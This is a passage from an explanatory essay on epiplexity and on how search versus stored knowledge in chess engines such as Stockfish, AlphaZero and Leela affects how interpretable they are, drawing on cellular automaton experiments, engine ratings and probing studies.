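| A billion steps or more | Simulator | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The total cannot rise as T grows, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. Epiplexity can rise or fall, and here it goes from 100 to 50,000 and then down to 1,000.

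Whether the rules of thumb are worth storing also depends on the amount of data. With n positions, guessing takes 100 + n bits and the pattern program takes 50,000 + n/40, so storing the rules saves bits only above about 51,000 positions. This is why epiplexity typically grows with the size of the dataset.

Epiplexity doesn't always peak at a middle time limit. In Nim, the nim-sum rule is short, fast and always right, so it is the best program as soon as the observer has time to run it, and a larger limit doesn't yield a better one. Epiplexity rises and then falls only in games where the short program is slow and the fast program is long. Chess looks like such a game, though nobody has ruled out a short, fast rule for it.

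Mathematics may be another case, since its axioms are short but its textbooks are long. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, an online explainer, points out that a few lines of code could test every possible string and list every theorem the proof checker Lean accepts. An observer without time for that search does better with a longer program that stores the most reusable pieces of mathematics.

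### Reading structure off a training curve

Nobody can check every program, so the estimates use neural networks. The researchers measure how much a network has learned by looking at its training process rather than counting its weights, because even a network with billions of weights learns very little from a handful of examples.

The simpler method, prequential coding, can be illustrated with two people who start with identical untrained networks. One sends the other data in batches, encoding each batch with the network's current predictions. Both then train on that batch, so their networks stay identical. By the end, the receiver has the data and a trained network, and the number of bits sent is the area under the training curve, which plots the loss (the average number of bits needed per unit of data) against time. To estimate how many of those bits describe the network, the method subtracts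 the number needed to encode the same data with the finished network. If four batches take 9, 6, 5 and 5 bits to send, and would take 5 bits each with the finished network, the estimate is 25 − 20 = 5 bits.

On a graph, this is the area between the training curve and its final level. The area is zero for pure noise, because the curve never drops, and small for a trivial pattern, because the curve drops at once. It is large only if the network keeps improving for a long time.

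The subtraction isn't rigorous. The difference between two upper bounds need not bound anything, and the method doesn't guarantee that the program it measures would run in time. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter method. A student network generates candidate batches of data. A teacher network, usually one training on the real data, picks a candidate so that its choices look like samples of its own output, and the student trains on that batch. A receiver with the same student and random seed can regenerate all the candidates, so the message only has to contain the chosen candidate's number. This takes few bits when the teacher and student nearly agree. Together, the messages form an actual program for building the student.

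*From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses both methods. The area estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. To find the best total for a given T, the researchers train networks of many sizes for different lengths of time. Training a network with N weights on D tokens (the units of data it reads) and then using it to predict M more takes roughly 6ND + 2NM operations, so the time limit covers both training and use.

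These estimates can only detect structure that networks learn. Zhou and Riis found that a trained value network did no better than random guessing on large Nim boards. Its training curve would presumably be flat, so the estimate would classify Nim as noise, even though the nim-sum rule leaves no entropy. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* lists the restriction to one kind of network as a source of error that should matter little in most cases, but parity is a clear exception.

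Qiu and colleagues' method also shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to the amount of structure. When they held performance fixed and increased the number of weights a hundredfold, the program for building the network got shorter. However, the method doesn't register when a network forgets what it learned, because the measured length only grows during training.

### Rules 15, 30 and 54

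The paper's first experiments use elementary cellular automata. Each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the next colour for each of the eight possible colour combinations of three cells, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

The researchers chose rules 15, 30 and 54. They ran each on random rows of 64 cells for 1,000 steps to get past the start-up behaviour, recorded the state, and then ran it for 48 more steps. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, had to predict the later state from the earlier one.

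Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern. The networks learned it almost immediately, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. They made no progress on rule 30, so the estimate was maximal entropy and no epiplexity. On rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly during training, which gave medium entropy and high epiplexity.

Applying any of these rules 48 times takes an equally short program and the same number of steps, but the rules differ in how much a predictor can work out without doing all the steps. In Wolfram's terms, epiplexity measures the pockets of reducibility that an observer with a given amount of time can use.

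Another experiment with rule 30 complicates the contrast between search and structure. The researchers used a row of 32 cells and only four steps, which the networks could learn, but hid up to five cells of the starting row. The networks still reached the best possible loss, and the estimated epiplexity went up. The computation the networks needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they had learned to try every combination and discard those that the visible output contradicted.

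The program that produced the data never had to guess any hidden cells. The paper compares this to writing a murder mystery, an example it borrows from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author can choose the murderer first, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. If the networks did learn to search through the hidden cells, their weights contained an extra algorithm for an interpreter to find.

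### When working it out becomes cheaper

The closest real counterpart to the three-program example is an experiment with rule 54 over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others first wrote out intermediate rows, dividing the 64 steps into 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal stages. With 16 stages, each prediction covered only four steps. The paper compares writing out these rows to a chain of thought. The extra rows counted towards both the time limit and the description length, so the comparison accounted for the help they gave the staged models.

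When compute was limited, the direct predictors gave the shortest total description, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Above a compute threshold, the 16-stage model gave the shortest description instead, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Models with 2, 4 or 8 stages never gave the shortest description, probably because their stages were still too long to simplify the prediction much, while the extra rows were a disadvantage.

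According to the paper, the direct predictors must have been learning about gliders, small patterns that travel along the row, and about what happens when gliders collide. That knowledge lets a predictor skip steps. The 16-stage model had probably learned the eight-bit rule and just applied it over and over. Both accounts fit the curves, but they were inferred from those curves rather than from examining the networks.

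I think the drop itself is reliable, and it is the paper's clearest evidence that extra computation can replace stored structure. It is less clearly evidence about search, because the 16-stage model does a single calculation in small steps rather than generating alternatives and keeping the best one. The experiment therefore supports a broader claim, that learned shortcuts can become unnecessary when the model has enough compute to carry out any method of working out the answer. Search is only one such method.

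The paper also proposes a general definition based on this pattern. A process is "epiplexity-emergent" if a slower and a faster observer need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the slower one needs a longer program to predict many steps, and the difference in length keeps growing with the size of the system. Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton with gliders and other moving patterns, seems a natural example. Nobody has proved that it meets the definition, and according to the paper, a proof will probably be hard because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns. For now, the evidence that such systems exist comes from rule 54.

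### AlphaZero and minimax

An appendix to the paper applies the same reasoning to games. Minimax works backwards from the end of a game, as the Nim search program does. A short minimax program can find the best strategy if given time exponential in the size of the board. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, has tens of millions of parameters (weights and other trained numbers).

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, AlphaZero's training procedure is also a short program, and it used no human games. Shannon's information theory and Kolmogorov complexity both imply that running a short program on a small input can't create much information. According to the paper, though, the computation did create information for observers who cannot repeat it. For an observer with unlimited time, the best strategy for chess contains little information, because the rules and minimax are enough to reproduce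 it, but a player with any realistic amount of time needs something like AlphaZero's network.

This is the purest form of the claim that search removes structure, but the comparison is only theoretical. Nobody has measured the epiplexity of good chess play at different time limits, and Qiu and colleagues' results show that the number of parameters is a poor substitute. Minimax also can't run on a full chessboard, so chess would lose its structure only at a time limit far beyond what any real engine can reach.

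A less extreme way to do without the stored network is to run AlphaZero's training procedure from scratch, which an observer with thousands of hours on Google's AI chips could do. By the definition, that observer doesn't need to store the trained weights, because a short program can rebuild them within the time limit. Epiplexity would then be low even though the system still plays using learned heuristics. So a drop in epiplexity shows that an observer has enough compute to recompute something, but not whether the recomputing happens during training or during play, which is the distinction the question about search depends on.

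Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use a version of the measure that fits the question better. They study language models that set themselves problems and learn from the results, and they give the observer one budget for parameters and another for computation at the time of use. They advise raising both budgets as training proceeds so that the model can absorb more structure. But their inequality for larger budgets guarantees only that the total description does not get longer. The structural part can still shrink, as the made-up game shows.

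### The same chess games in two orders

Researchers have also used chess to study what a network learns when there is an easy way to calculate the answer. They arranged game records from the website Lichess in two ways, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position before the moves. Both versions contain the same information. A network that sees the moves first only has to update the board after each one to get the final position, while a network that sees the final position first has to infer how the game might have gone.

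The second order was harder to predict and also had higher epiplexity. At small compute budgets there was no difference, probably because the networks had only learned surface statistics common to both versions.

The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter networks from each group on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The groups did equally well on chess puzzles rated above 2,000 for difficulty. The networks that had seen the position first did clearly better at judging how far ahead one side was, using nine categories based on the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations. The harder order seems to have made them learn more about chess positions, including some things that helped on a new task.

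An interpreter would probably find more chess knowledge in the second group of networks. This suggests that a network can learn less about a subject when an easy calculation is available, which is a milder version of the rule 54 result. As before, no system in the experiment searched during use, and the puzzle result shows that extra structure doesn't help with every task.

### More computing on natural data

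*From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls rule 54 "a more uncommon situation" because the brute-force solution was feasible. For natural data, the paper predicts that more computing will reveal more structure. A program that simulates the basic laws of physics might, in principle, be a much shorter way to produce text or photographs, but no physical observer could ever run it.

The paper supports this expectation with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how a network's loss falls as it gets larger and trains on more data. For language, when compute is scarce relative to data, epiplexity grows roughly as T^0.19, so ten times the compute gives about 55% more structure. For a fixed dataset, epiplexity eventually levels off, and it levels off higher when the dataset is bigger.

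The scaling laws describe networks that predict directly, where extra compute goes into bigger networks and longer training. They don't cover systems that spend extra compute trying out possibilities before answering, and the argument about search concerns those systems. The expected growth is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems against the claim that more computation removes structure outside toy examples.

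Chess engines probably lie between rule 54 and natural text. The rules of chess are short and fully known, as in rule 54, but searching every possible game is infeasible, as complete brute force is for text. Engines can still search some moves ahead, and under the definition each extra move of look-ahead could either replace a little stored knowledge or make better knowledge more valuable.

Several papers from 2026 test whether epiplexity measures anything useful. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the link between epiplexity and performance on new kinds of task "largely untested" before their work. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a text collection. Models whose training text had higher estimated epiplexity did better on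 seven other tasks, with a correlation of 0.88. That correlation is strong, but it comes from only five models and is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

They also built a method that picks training text to maximise epiplexity. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy on a set of benchmarks with this method, 42.8% with the best earlier method, and 42.2% with no selection. The gain is modest and in the direction the theory predicts.

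*PRECOCIAL* (2026), which searches for programs that generate useful training data, found that networks generally predicted ordinary text better after training on data with higher epiplexity (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, a measure of prediction error). The leftover entropy did not show this relationship. Epiplexity was less reliable within a single search. In two of the three searches, a program from an intermediate round had more epiplexity than the final program, even though the final program led to better predictions. The estimates therefore seem good enough to tell broad kinds of data apart but too coarse to rank similar data, so they may also be too coarse to compare two similar chess engines.

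### Program length and human understanding

All of these tests measure whether stored structure helps machines. For interpretability, people must also be able to follow that structure, which the definition doesn't require.

Suppose every file in a dataset contains the same random 1,000-bit password. Any program that predicts the files well has to store the password, so the password adds about 1,000 bits to the epiplexity, even though knowing it doesn't help anyone understand the files better.

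The paper's proof that epiplexity can grow without limit relies on data of this sort. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The data consist of random numbers, each followed by a version of itself scrambled with a fixed secret key. A program that contains the key can predict the scrambled half perfectly, and the proof shows that for at least one key, the best program can't be very short. So the only data proven to have growing epiplexity have a secret key as their "structure". Even for these data, the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth in the data's length, which is much slower than the growth estimated for natural data.

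In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) address this gap by dividing the length of a network's explanation in two. One portion describes the network's parts and how they connect, and the other relates those parts to ideas people already have. Shortening the first can lengthen the second, for example if a few tangled parts replace many simple ones. They write, "A concise description is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret." The hope that compression leads to understanding rests on a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. Gauderis and colleagues prove their results without assuming this conjecture. They also suggest epiplexity as a possible improvement on ordinary description length, which assumes unlimited computing power and so models human readers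 badly.

Epiplexity therefore supports part of the argument about search by making precise the idea that a system with little time has to store regularities, while one with more time may get the same answers with fewer of them. It doesn't show that researchers can find those regularities in the weights or put them into words.

Like the Nim search program, the simulator in the made-up game has a short algorithm (1,000 bits, compared with 50,000 for the pattern program) but can justify a single answer only by listing lines of play. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that giving a learner a simulator's source code can make the epiplexity of its output collapse. This happens for a learner with time to run the code. A person who knows the eight bits of rule 54 still can't predict what a row of cells will become 64 steps later just by looking at it.

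A human reader is also an observer with a time limit, and a very low one. Epiplexity depends on the data and the limit, so changing how a machine computes its answers doesn't change the data's epiplexity for that reader. If gliders were the best way for a slow observer to predict rule 54 before anyone built the 16-stage model, they still are. But the best machine no longer has to contain them, so someone interpreting it can't count on finding them in its weights.

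In principle, researchers can recover such a network by training one to predict the slow system's results under a tighter time limit, as in distillation of search. The direct predictors of rule 54 were in effect such networks, because a simulator had produced all their training data. But these networks could give only an incomplete explanation. In the made-up game, the 5,000 bits that the pattern program leaves unpredicted come from positions where its rules of thumb give uncertain or wrong predictions. The pattern program can't explain why the simulator's answer differs in those positions, which is where someone is most likely to ask.

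## Game engines with more and less search

Chess engines combine search with stored knowledge. Their developers have changed the mix several times and measured how each change affected playing strength. This makes the engines a good test of whether real systems behave like the made-up game, where extra computation made stored rules of thumb unnecessary.

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which is calculated from match results. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other, and a player 200 points ahead should score about 75%. Ratings from different groups of opponents are not comparable.

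### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish looks a limited number of turns ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards by minimax, passing back the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's. Alpha-beta search gets the same result without examining every position.

Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has three replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of 2, 3 and 5, where higher is better for White. Black would choose the 2, so A is worth 2. If the first reply to B leads to a score of 1, then B is worth at most 1, whatever the other two replies lead to. A is better, so the program can drop B after examining four of the six positions. If it had started with B, it would have had to examine all six.

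With 30 legal moves on every turn, a full search eight turns deep ends in about 656 billion positions. An alpha-beta search that always tried the best move first would need to examine only about 1.6 million of them. Programs can't identify the best move before searching, so they estimate which moves to try first. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Stockfish of that time did this. The engine ranked moves with a shallow search and used that ranking to order them for a deeper one, with extra rules that favoured promising captures and moves that had worked elsewhere in the tree.

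A bad ordering only slows the search. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022) explains that other shortcuts can make the program miss the right move. Futility pruning abandons a position that already looks much worse than another the player could have reached. Late move reductions search the moves near the end of the list less deeply, on the assumption that the ordering was good. These mistakes disappear as the search gets deeper, so with unlimited time Stockfish would find the best line. With limited time, a reported depth of 40 doesn't mean that Stockfish has considered every sequence of 40 turns.

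Stockfish plays out captures until the position is quiet before scoring it, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading. In 2017, the evaluation function that produced the score was a weighted sum of features written by hand, such as the material on each side, pawn structure and king safety.

### How AlphaZero and Leela choose a move

AlphaZero replaces the hand-written knowledge with a neural network. The network assigns a probability to each proposed move and estimates the result as a number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Leela Chess Zero works in much the same way.

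Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one position at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and keeps following the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. P(a) is the network's probability for the move. N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, and N is the number that passed through the position. Q(a) is the average result those simulations estimated for the move, and C controls how readily the search explores. The network then evaluates the new position, and its estimate goes into the averages for every move on the path. When time runs out, the program plays the move that received the most simulations.

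Suppose C = 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position with two legal moves. The first move has a probability of 0.95, 99 visits and an average of 0.20, so its total is 0.20 + 0.95 × 10/100 = 0.295. The second has a probability of 0.05, one visit and an average of 0.05, so its total is 0.05 + 0.05 × 10/2 = 0.30. The next simulation therefore tries the second move. If that move's average stays at 0.05, its total drops to about 0.22 and the search returns to the first. The search occasionally tries low-probability moves, but a move like this must do well early to get many more visits.

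Monte Carlo tree search values a branch by averaging over every position it explored there, while alpha-beta passes back the score of one position. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta would carry the largest error to the top of the tree.

AlphaZero uses the same search procedure for chess, shogi and Go. Only the rules and the weights change, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. So all of AlphaZero's chess knowledge beyond the rules is in its weights. A person can learn the search algorithm in an afternoon, but it doesn't explain why a knight belongs on a particular square.

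### Turning search into stored patterns

AlphaZero begins its training with random weights and plays against itself, running 800 simulations for every move. Each position from these games supplies two targets. One is z, the final result. The other is π, the share of the simulations that went to each move. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's estimate of the result and p(a) is its probability for move *a*. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises probabilities that differ from the search's shares, and the last keeps the weights from growing too large.

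If the network gives a move a probability of 20% and the search uses 560 of its 800 simulations on it, the training target for that move is 70%. Once the network outputs something close to 70%, later searches reach the move sooner and can use more simulations on what follows it. In each round of training, the network therefore learns part of what the previous searches found, and the next searches start from there. This distillation of search is repeated thousands of times. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero generalises, as becoming "its own teacher".

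AlphaZero's chess network trained for nine hours on 44 million games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games by search and 64 chips of a newer type to adjust the network's weights, so most of the hardware was running searches. A system that looks like a pattern-learner when it plays may have done a great deal of searching during training.

The training targets leave out nearly all of that work. A search might contain the exact line that shows why a tempting move loses a rook, but training keeps only the shares and the final result. The network has to find its own regularities that reproduce these targets, and the formula does not favour ones that a chess player would recognise. Finding out whether the network learns recognisable ones anyway requires experiments on its internals.

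### How much strength comes from search

The largest recorded effect of search comes from Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the fully trained AlphaGo Zero, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without look-ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055. If the Elo formula holds across a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would beat the complete program about once in 200,000 games.

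The network in turn makes the search far more selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. With a minute for each move, AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 and drew the rest, searching under five million positions per move to Stockfish's over four billion. The patterns stored in its network made its search trace almost a thousand times shorter, though still far too long for a person to read.

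Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They ran a tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela: one with a small search, and two that each used only one of the network's two outputs.

| Program | Move probabilities only | Result estimates only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
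| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero over its better searchless version, and 440 to Leela. The gaps are much smaller than in Go, partly because 400 simulations is a light search and partly because strong chess players draw so often, which narrows the rating differences. Leela's network without search is nearly as strong as the older AlphaZero with it, so better stored patterns had replaced almost all of what AlphaZero gained from searching. Adding search to Leela still improved it by nearly as much again.

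In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra training it takes to replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He then had saved versions of the models play while searching between one and 512 positions. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed roughly a fifteenfold cut in test-time compute with no loss of strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. At that rate, cutting a 512-position search to one position takes about 200 times as much training compute.

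Jones had expected test-time compute to improve play much less than the same amount of training compute. His explanation for their nearly equal effect is that a search has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across all the positions that might come up. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites the trade-off between the two as a known property of AlphaZero, along with evidence from Connect Four and Pentago that strength grows steadily with training compute. The exchange rate still comes from one simple game on small boards.

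This is good evidence that a searching system can match a better-trained one while storing less, which is one premise of the argument that search removes structure. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had compared what the two kinds of Hex network contain. A network with a hundredth of the training has presumably stored fewer regularities, but it may instead have stored the same ones less accurately.

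Ruoss and colleagues also built a chess program that plays without search. They collected 10 million human games from Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which would have taken a single copy about 24 years. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the 15.3 billion resulting scores. To choose a move, the program predicts a score for each legal move and plays the one with the highest. It still compares moves, but it never examines the opponent's replies.

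The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorisation can't explain these results, since almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. In a tournament against other programs, the network was rated 2299, 412 points below the 2711 of the engine that had supplied its training scores. Doubling the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters had added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is still out of reach.

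The 412 points are a real-world counterpart to the 5,000 bits that the pattern program didn't predict in the made-up game. The network can't be used to explain Stockfish's moves in the positions those points come from.

Some stored patterns handle positions that search handles badly. The Leela team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position where the only way to draw is to set up a fortress, an arrangement that the stronger side can never break into. Their 240-million-parameter network finds the move and evaluates the position as drawn. A program without that pattern could search many moves ahead and find only that nothing had happened yet. Here the stored pattern replaces a very large search tree, and it corresponds to an idea that players already have a name for.

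These ratings are now out of date. Today's leading engine, Stockfish, is a later version of the one AlphaZero beat, and according to the Stockfish 19 release notes, it consistently takes first place in engine championships. It still runs an alpha-beta search, but a small, fast neural network now evaluates the positions. That network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a strong Leela network. Leela learned its weights from self-play searches, and those weights shaped the network that Stockfish uses in its own search. Whether Stockfish counts as "search-heavy" or "pattern-based" therefore depends mostly on which part of it is being considered.

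### Perfect tables and the human window

Endgame tablebases are the extreme case of stored knowledge. They list the best move in every position with at most six or seven pieces. A program computes them in advance by working backwards from the final positions, as the Nim search did. An engine can then play these positions perfectly just by looking them up.

In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built such a table, with about four million entries, for king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen wins from almost every starting position, and chess masters could ordinarily do so against any human defender. With best play on both sides, the hardest positions take 31 moves to reach mate or the capture of the rook. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, reproduces AI researcher Donald Michie's account of a 1977 conference in Toronto. Two International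 Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against Thompson's table there and could not win, despite many attempts.

They wanted to know what ideas lay behind the defence, but neither Thompson nor the program could provide an explanation. Michie hoped for the sort of answer a coach might give, such as that White must first drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. The table contained no such statements, and Michie concluded that it had "no conceptual interface".

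Thompson's table does no searching during play, yet experts still got no usable reason from it. This case challenges the view that search makes a system opaque. The table stores the results of an exhaustive search one by one, without compression, so a person reading it learns as little about the next position as they would from the search tree.

Michie put the table at one end of a scale and a program that contains only the rules and calculates everything else at the other. Van Emden and Vellino explain that the program is easy to understand and check, but people couldn't do its calculations themselves because human short-term memory can hold only a few layers of moves. They add that anybody could play perfectly from the table, which could be printed like a telephone directory, but its entries don't include reasons for the moves.

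Michie called the region between them the human window. It contains programs that people can both understand and carry out. One kind of program sorts positions into classes and assigns a move to each. Another assigns each class a smaller goal, such as confining the king, and does a short search to reach it. Van Emden and Vellino think both kinds contain something like the ideas, themes and goals that Thompson's table lacked.

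Michie cared about this because of what happened at places like the Hoogovens steelworks. In the 1970s the company put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators as supervisors who could step in if something went wrong. The operators couldn't make sense of what the system was doing. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was working well, and after they learned to hold back, they failed to act when they should have stepped in.

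A balance of memory and calculation, as in the human window, is not enough to make a program understandable. AlphaZero, with a network of 27.6 million parameters and a moderate search, is far from both ends of the scale, but nobody can read its weights or work through its calculations by hand. Van Emden and Vellino say it is unclear how to place neural networks on the same scale as ordinary programs. Their two middle programs are understandable because a person chose the classes and goals, or at least could recognise them. A program in the middle of the scale can use such concepts, but it doesn't have to.

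They also argue that concepts save money. Processing and memory both cost something, so the cheapest program for an endgame should lie near the middle between relying on one and relying on the other, which is where the concepts are. That was a reasonable hope for endgames, but for the whole game, the cheapest strong programs reached that middle ground by learning from data.

### Stockfish loses its hand-written evaluation

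For most of its history, Stockfish could break down its score for any position into named terms, including material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. A player could see that the engine favored White mainly because of Black's exposed king, and could disagree with that assessment. This seemed to confirm that heuristics are the readable part of an engine.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network, NNUE, as an alternative to the existing evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* contrasts the old evaluation, which experts had built out of chess concepts, with the network, which learned from millions of positions and the scores that a moderately deep search had given them. Each evaluation took about twice as long, but the gain in quality outweighed the loss of speed. Version 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 Elo points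 stronger than its predecessor, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

By August 2023 the old evaluation was about 250 points weaker, and the developers deleted it from the code. (The Lichess forum post *SF wiki exploration* quotes these figures from the Stockfish documentation.) The release notes for Stockfish 16.1 describe this as a move to a "fully neural network-based approach". The meaning of the score had already changed in version 15.1. According to that version's release notes, +1 now stands for a certain likelihood of winning instead of the value of one pawn.

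Some users objected in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a thread on the forum TalkChess. One called the network a "blackbox" that offered only strength. Another said that grandmasters he knew found it useful to compare the two evaluations, because a disagreement between them pointed to something the old concepts had missed. A third user had never thought of the old evaluation as human-like. He said it had always produced typical computer play, and that if the network broke the old strategic principles, students of the game could rewrite their textbooks.

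The third contributor has a point. The named terms explained less than they appeared to, because Stockfish had always searched ahead and applied them to a quiet position at the end of a long line, perhaps ten moves after the one on the board. A player who wanted to know why Stockfish had moved a bishop would learn that king safety was good in that later position, but not why play had to get there.

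Still, the developers did remove something that people could read by moving ability from search into the network's weights. Maharaj and colleagues describe the network as a kind of multiplier of search depth, since it had learned to predict the outcome of a search. The engine became harder to read as it got more of its strength from learned patterns, even though relying more on search is what is supposed to make systems less interpretable.

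The comparison is somewhat unfair to learned patterns, because the old evaluation was readable by design: a person wrote it for other people to maintain. A fair comparison would be between two engines with trained networks that rely on search to different degrees. Still, this example disproves the general claim that heuristics are the readable part, since Stockfish's heuristics were readable only as long as people wrote them. Its search still consists of named procedures with stated assumptions, each of which programmers can debate.

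### The principal variation as a justification

The case for search rests largely on the principal variation, the line of best play for both sides that an engine displays with its score. In an alpha-beta search, the score of a move is exactly the score of the position at the end of this line. A person can play through the line and judge whether the score seems right for the final position. Neither a network's probability for a move nor a tablebase entry comes with anything comparable.

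When a line ends in checkmate, its result does not depend on a network's judgement. Since version 17, Stockfish has shown the complete line to checkmate whenever it announces a forced mate.

Maharaj and colleagues describe a case where such a line revealed a human expert's mistake. Plaskett's Puzzle is an endgame study that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White was supposed to force mate in 14 moves. Stockfish 14 found that on the fourth move Black's king can step to a different square and escape the mate, though White still wins. Anyone with a chessboard can confirm the flaw in a few minutes without trusting Stockfish or knowing how it works.

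One good line is enough for a refutation like that one, but proving that a mate is forced requires an answer to every defence. The corrected version of the puzzle has a forced mate in 15, so Black replies 14 times. If Black had just two legal moves each time, a complete proof would contain 2^14, or 16,384, lines, of which the principal variation is one. In practice, a player tries the defence that looks most troublesome, sees how the engine answers it, and repeats this until they can't think of another. The player usually ends up with justified confidence in the mate, and often some understanding of it, but has supplied much of the explanation by choosing which defences to try.

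Most lines end in a position that the network scores at, say, +0.4, rather than in mate, and the justification is then only as checkable as that score. Before 2020 a player could have asked for the terms that made up the score, so replacing the evaluation also weakened the principal variation as a justification.

AlphaZero and Leela also display a main line, but they calculate a move's value by averaging over thousands of positions, most of which are not on that line. Someone could agree with every move shown and with the assessment at the end of the line, and still not have seen most of the positions that produced the score.

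Leela also failed to find the mate in the corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle after searching 60 million positions. The line it displayed for the winning first move, a knight check, ended in a position that was clearly winning for Black, which doesn't help explain the error. The search statistics were more informative. Some 92.4% of the positions came after a different knight move, a capture, and only about 216,000 came after the check. The network had given the capture a probability of 15.75% and the check 7.40%. A separate part of the network, which predicts how long the game will last, had also rated the capture as the best way to prolong the game once every move seemed to lose.

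Stockfish found the mate only at a nominal depth of about 40, although the mate is 29 turns deep. Maharaj and colleagues trace the delay to late move reductions, since the solution's third move is a bishop check that gives up a knight and would come near the end of any sensible move list. A person can understand this cause completely, because the rule assumes that moves which lose material are usually bad, and here one of them wins. For Leela, the explanation goes no further than the network's 7.40% rating of the check, because the reason for that low rating is somewhere in the network's weights.

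## Search and heuristics inside trained networks

Researchers would have to study Leela's network itself to find out why it rated the winning check in Plaskett's Puzzle so low. They have now studied several game-playing networks this way, as well as language models doing arithmetic, and some of the networks contain something like a search of their own. The results also test the premise, so far supported only by a conjecture, that researchers can find what weights hold and explain it in terms people understand.

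### Probing and activation patching

When a network processes a chess position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to recover a fact from those numbers, such as whether White can capture the black queen. If the probe works on new positions, the activations contain that fact in an accessible form, though the network may not use it.

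Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on two nearly identical inputs, copy a few activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the output changes a lot, it depended on those activations. Ablation is a cruder version that replaces the activations with zeros or averages.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

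McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts. They used the component scores of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as mobility and king safety, and added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins. The positions came from 100,000 recorded human games. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers.

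Although AlphaZero had never seen a human game, probes recovered many human chess concepts more accurately from its activations than from the raw board. A probe on the tenth of the network's 20 layers could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. A few concepts never appeared, and most of those that probes recovered poorly were about pawns.

In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search plays out exchanges before scoring a position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

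In this small example, search makes stored knowledge unnecessary. But programmers wrote Stockfish 8's evaluation and left the knowledge out on purpose, so the example doesn't show that training would leave it out too.

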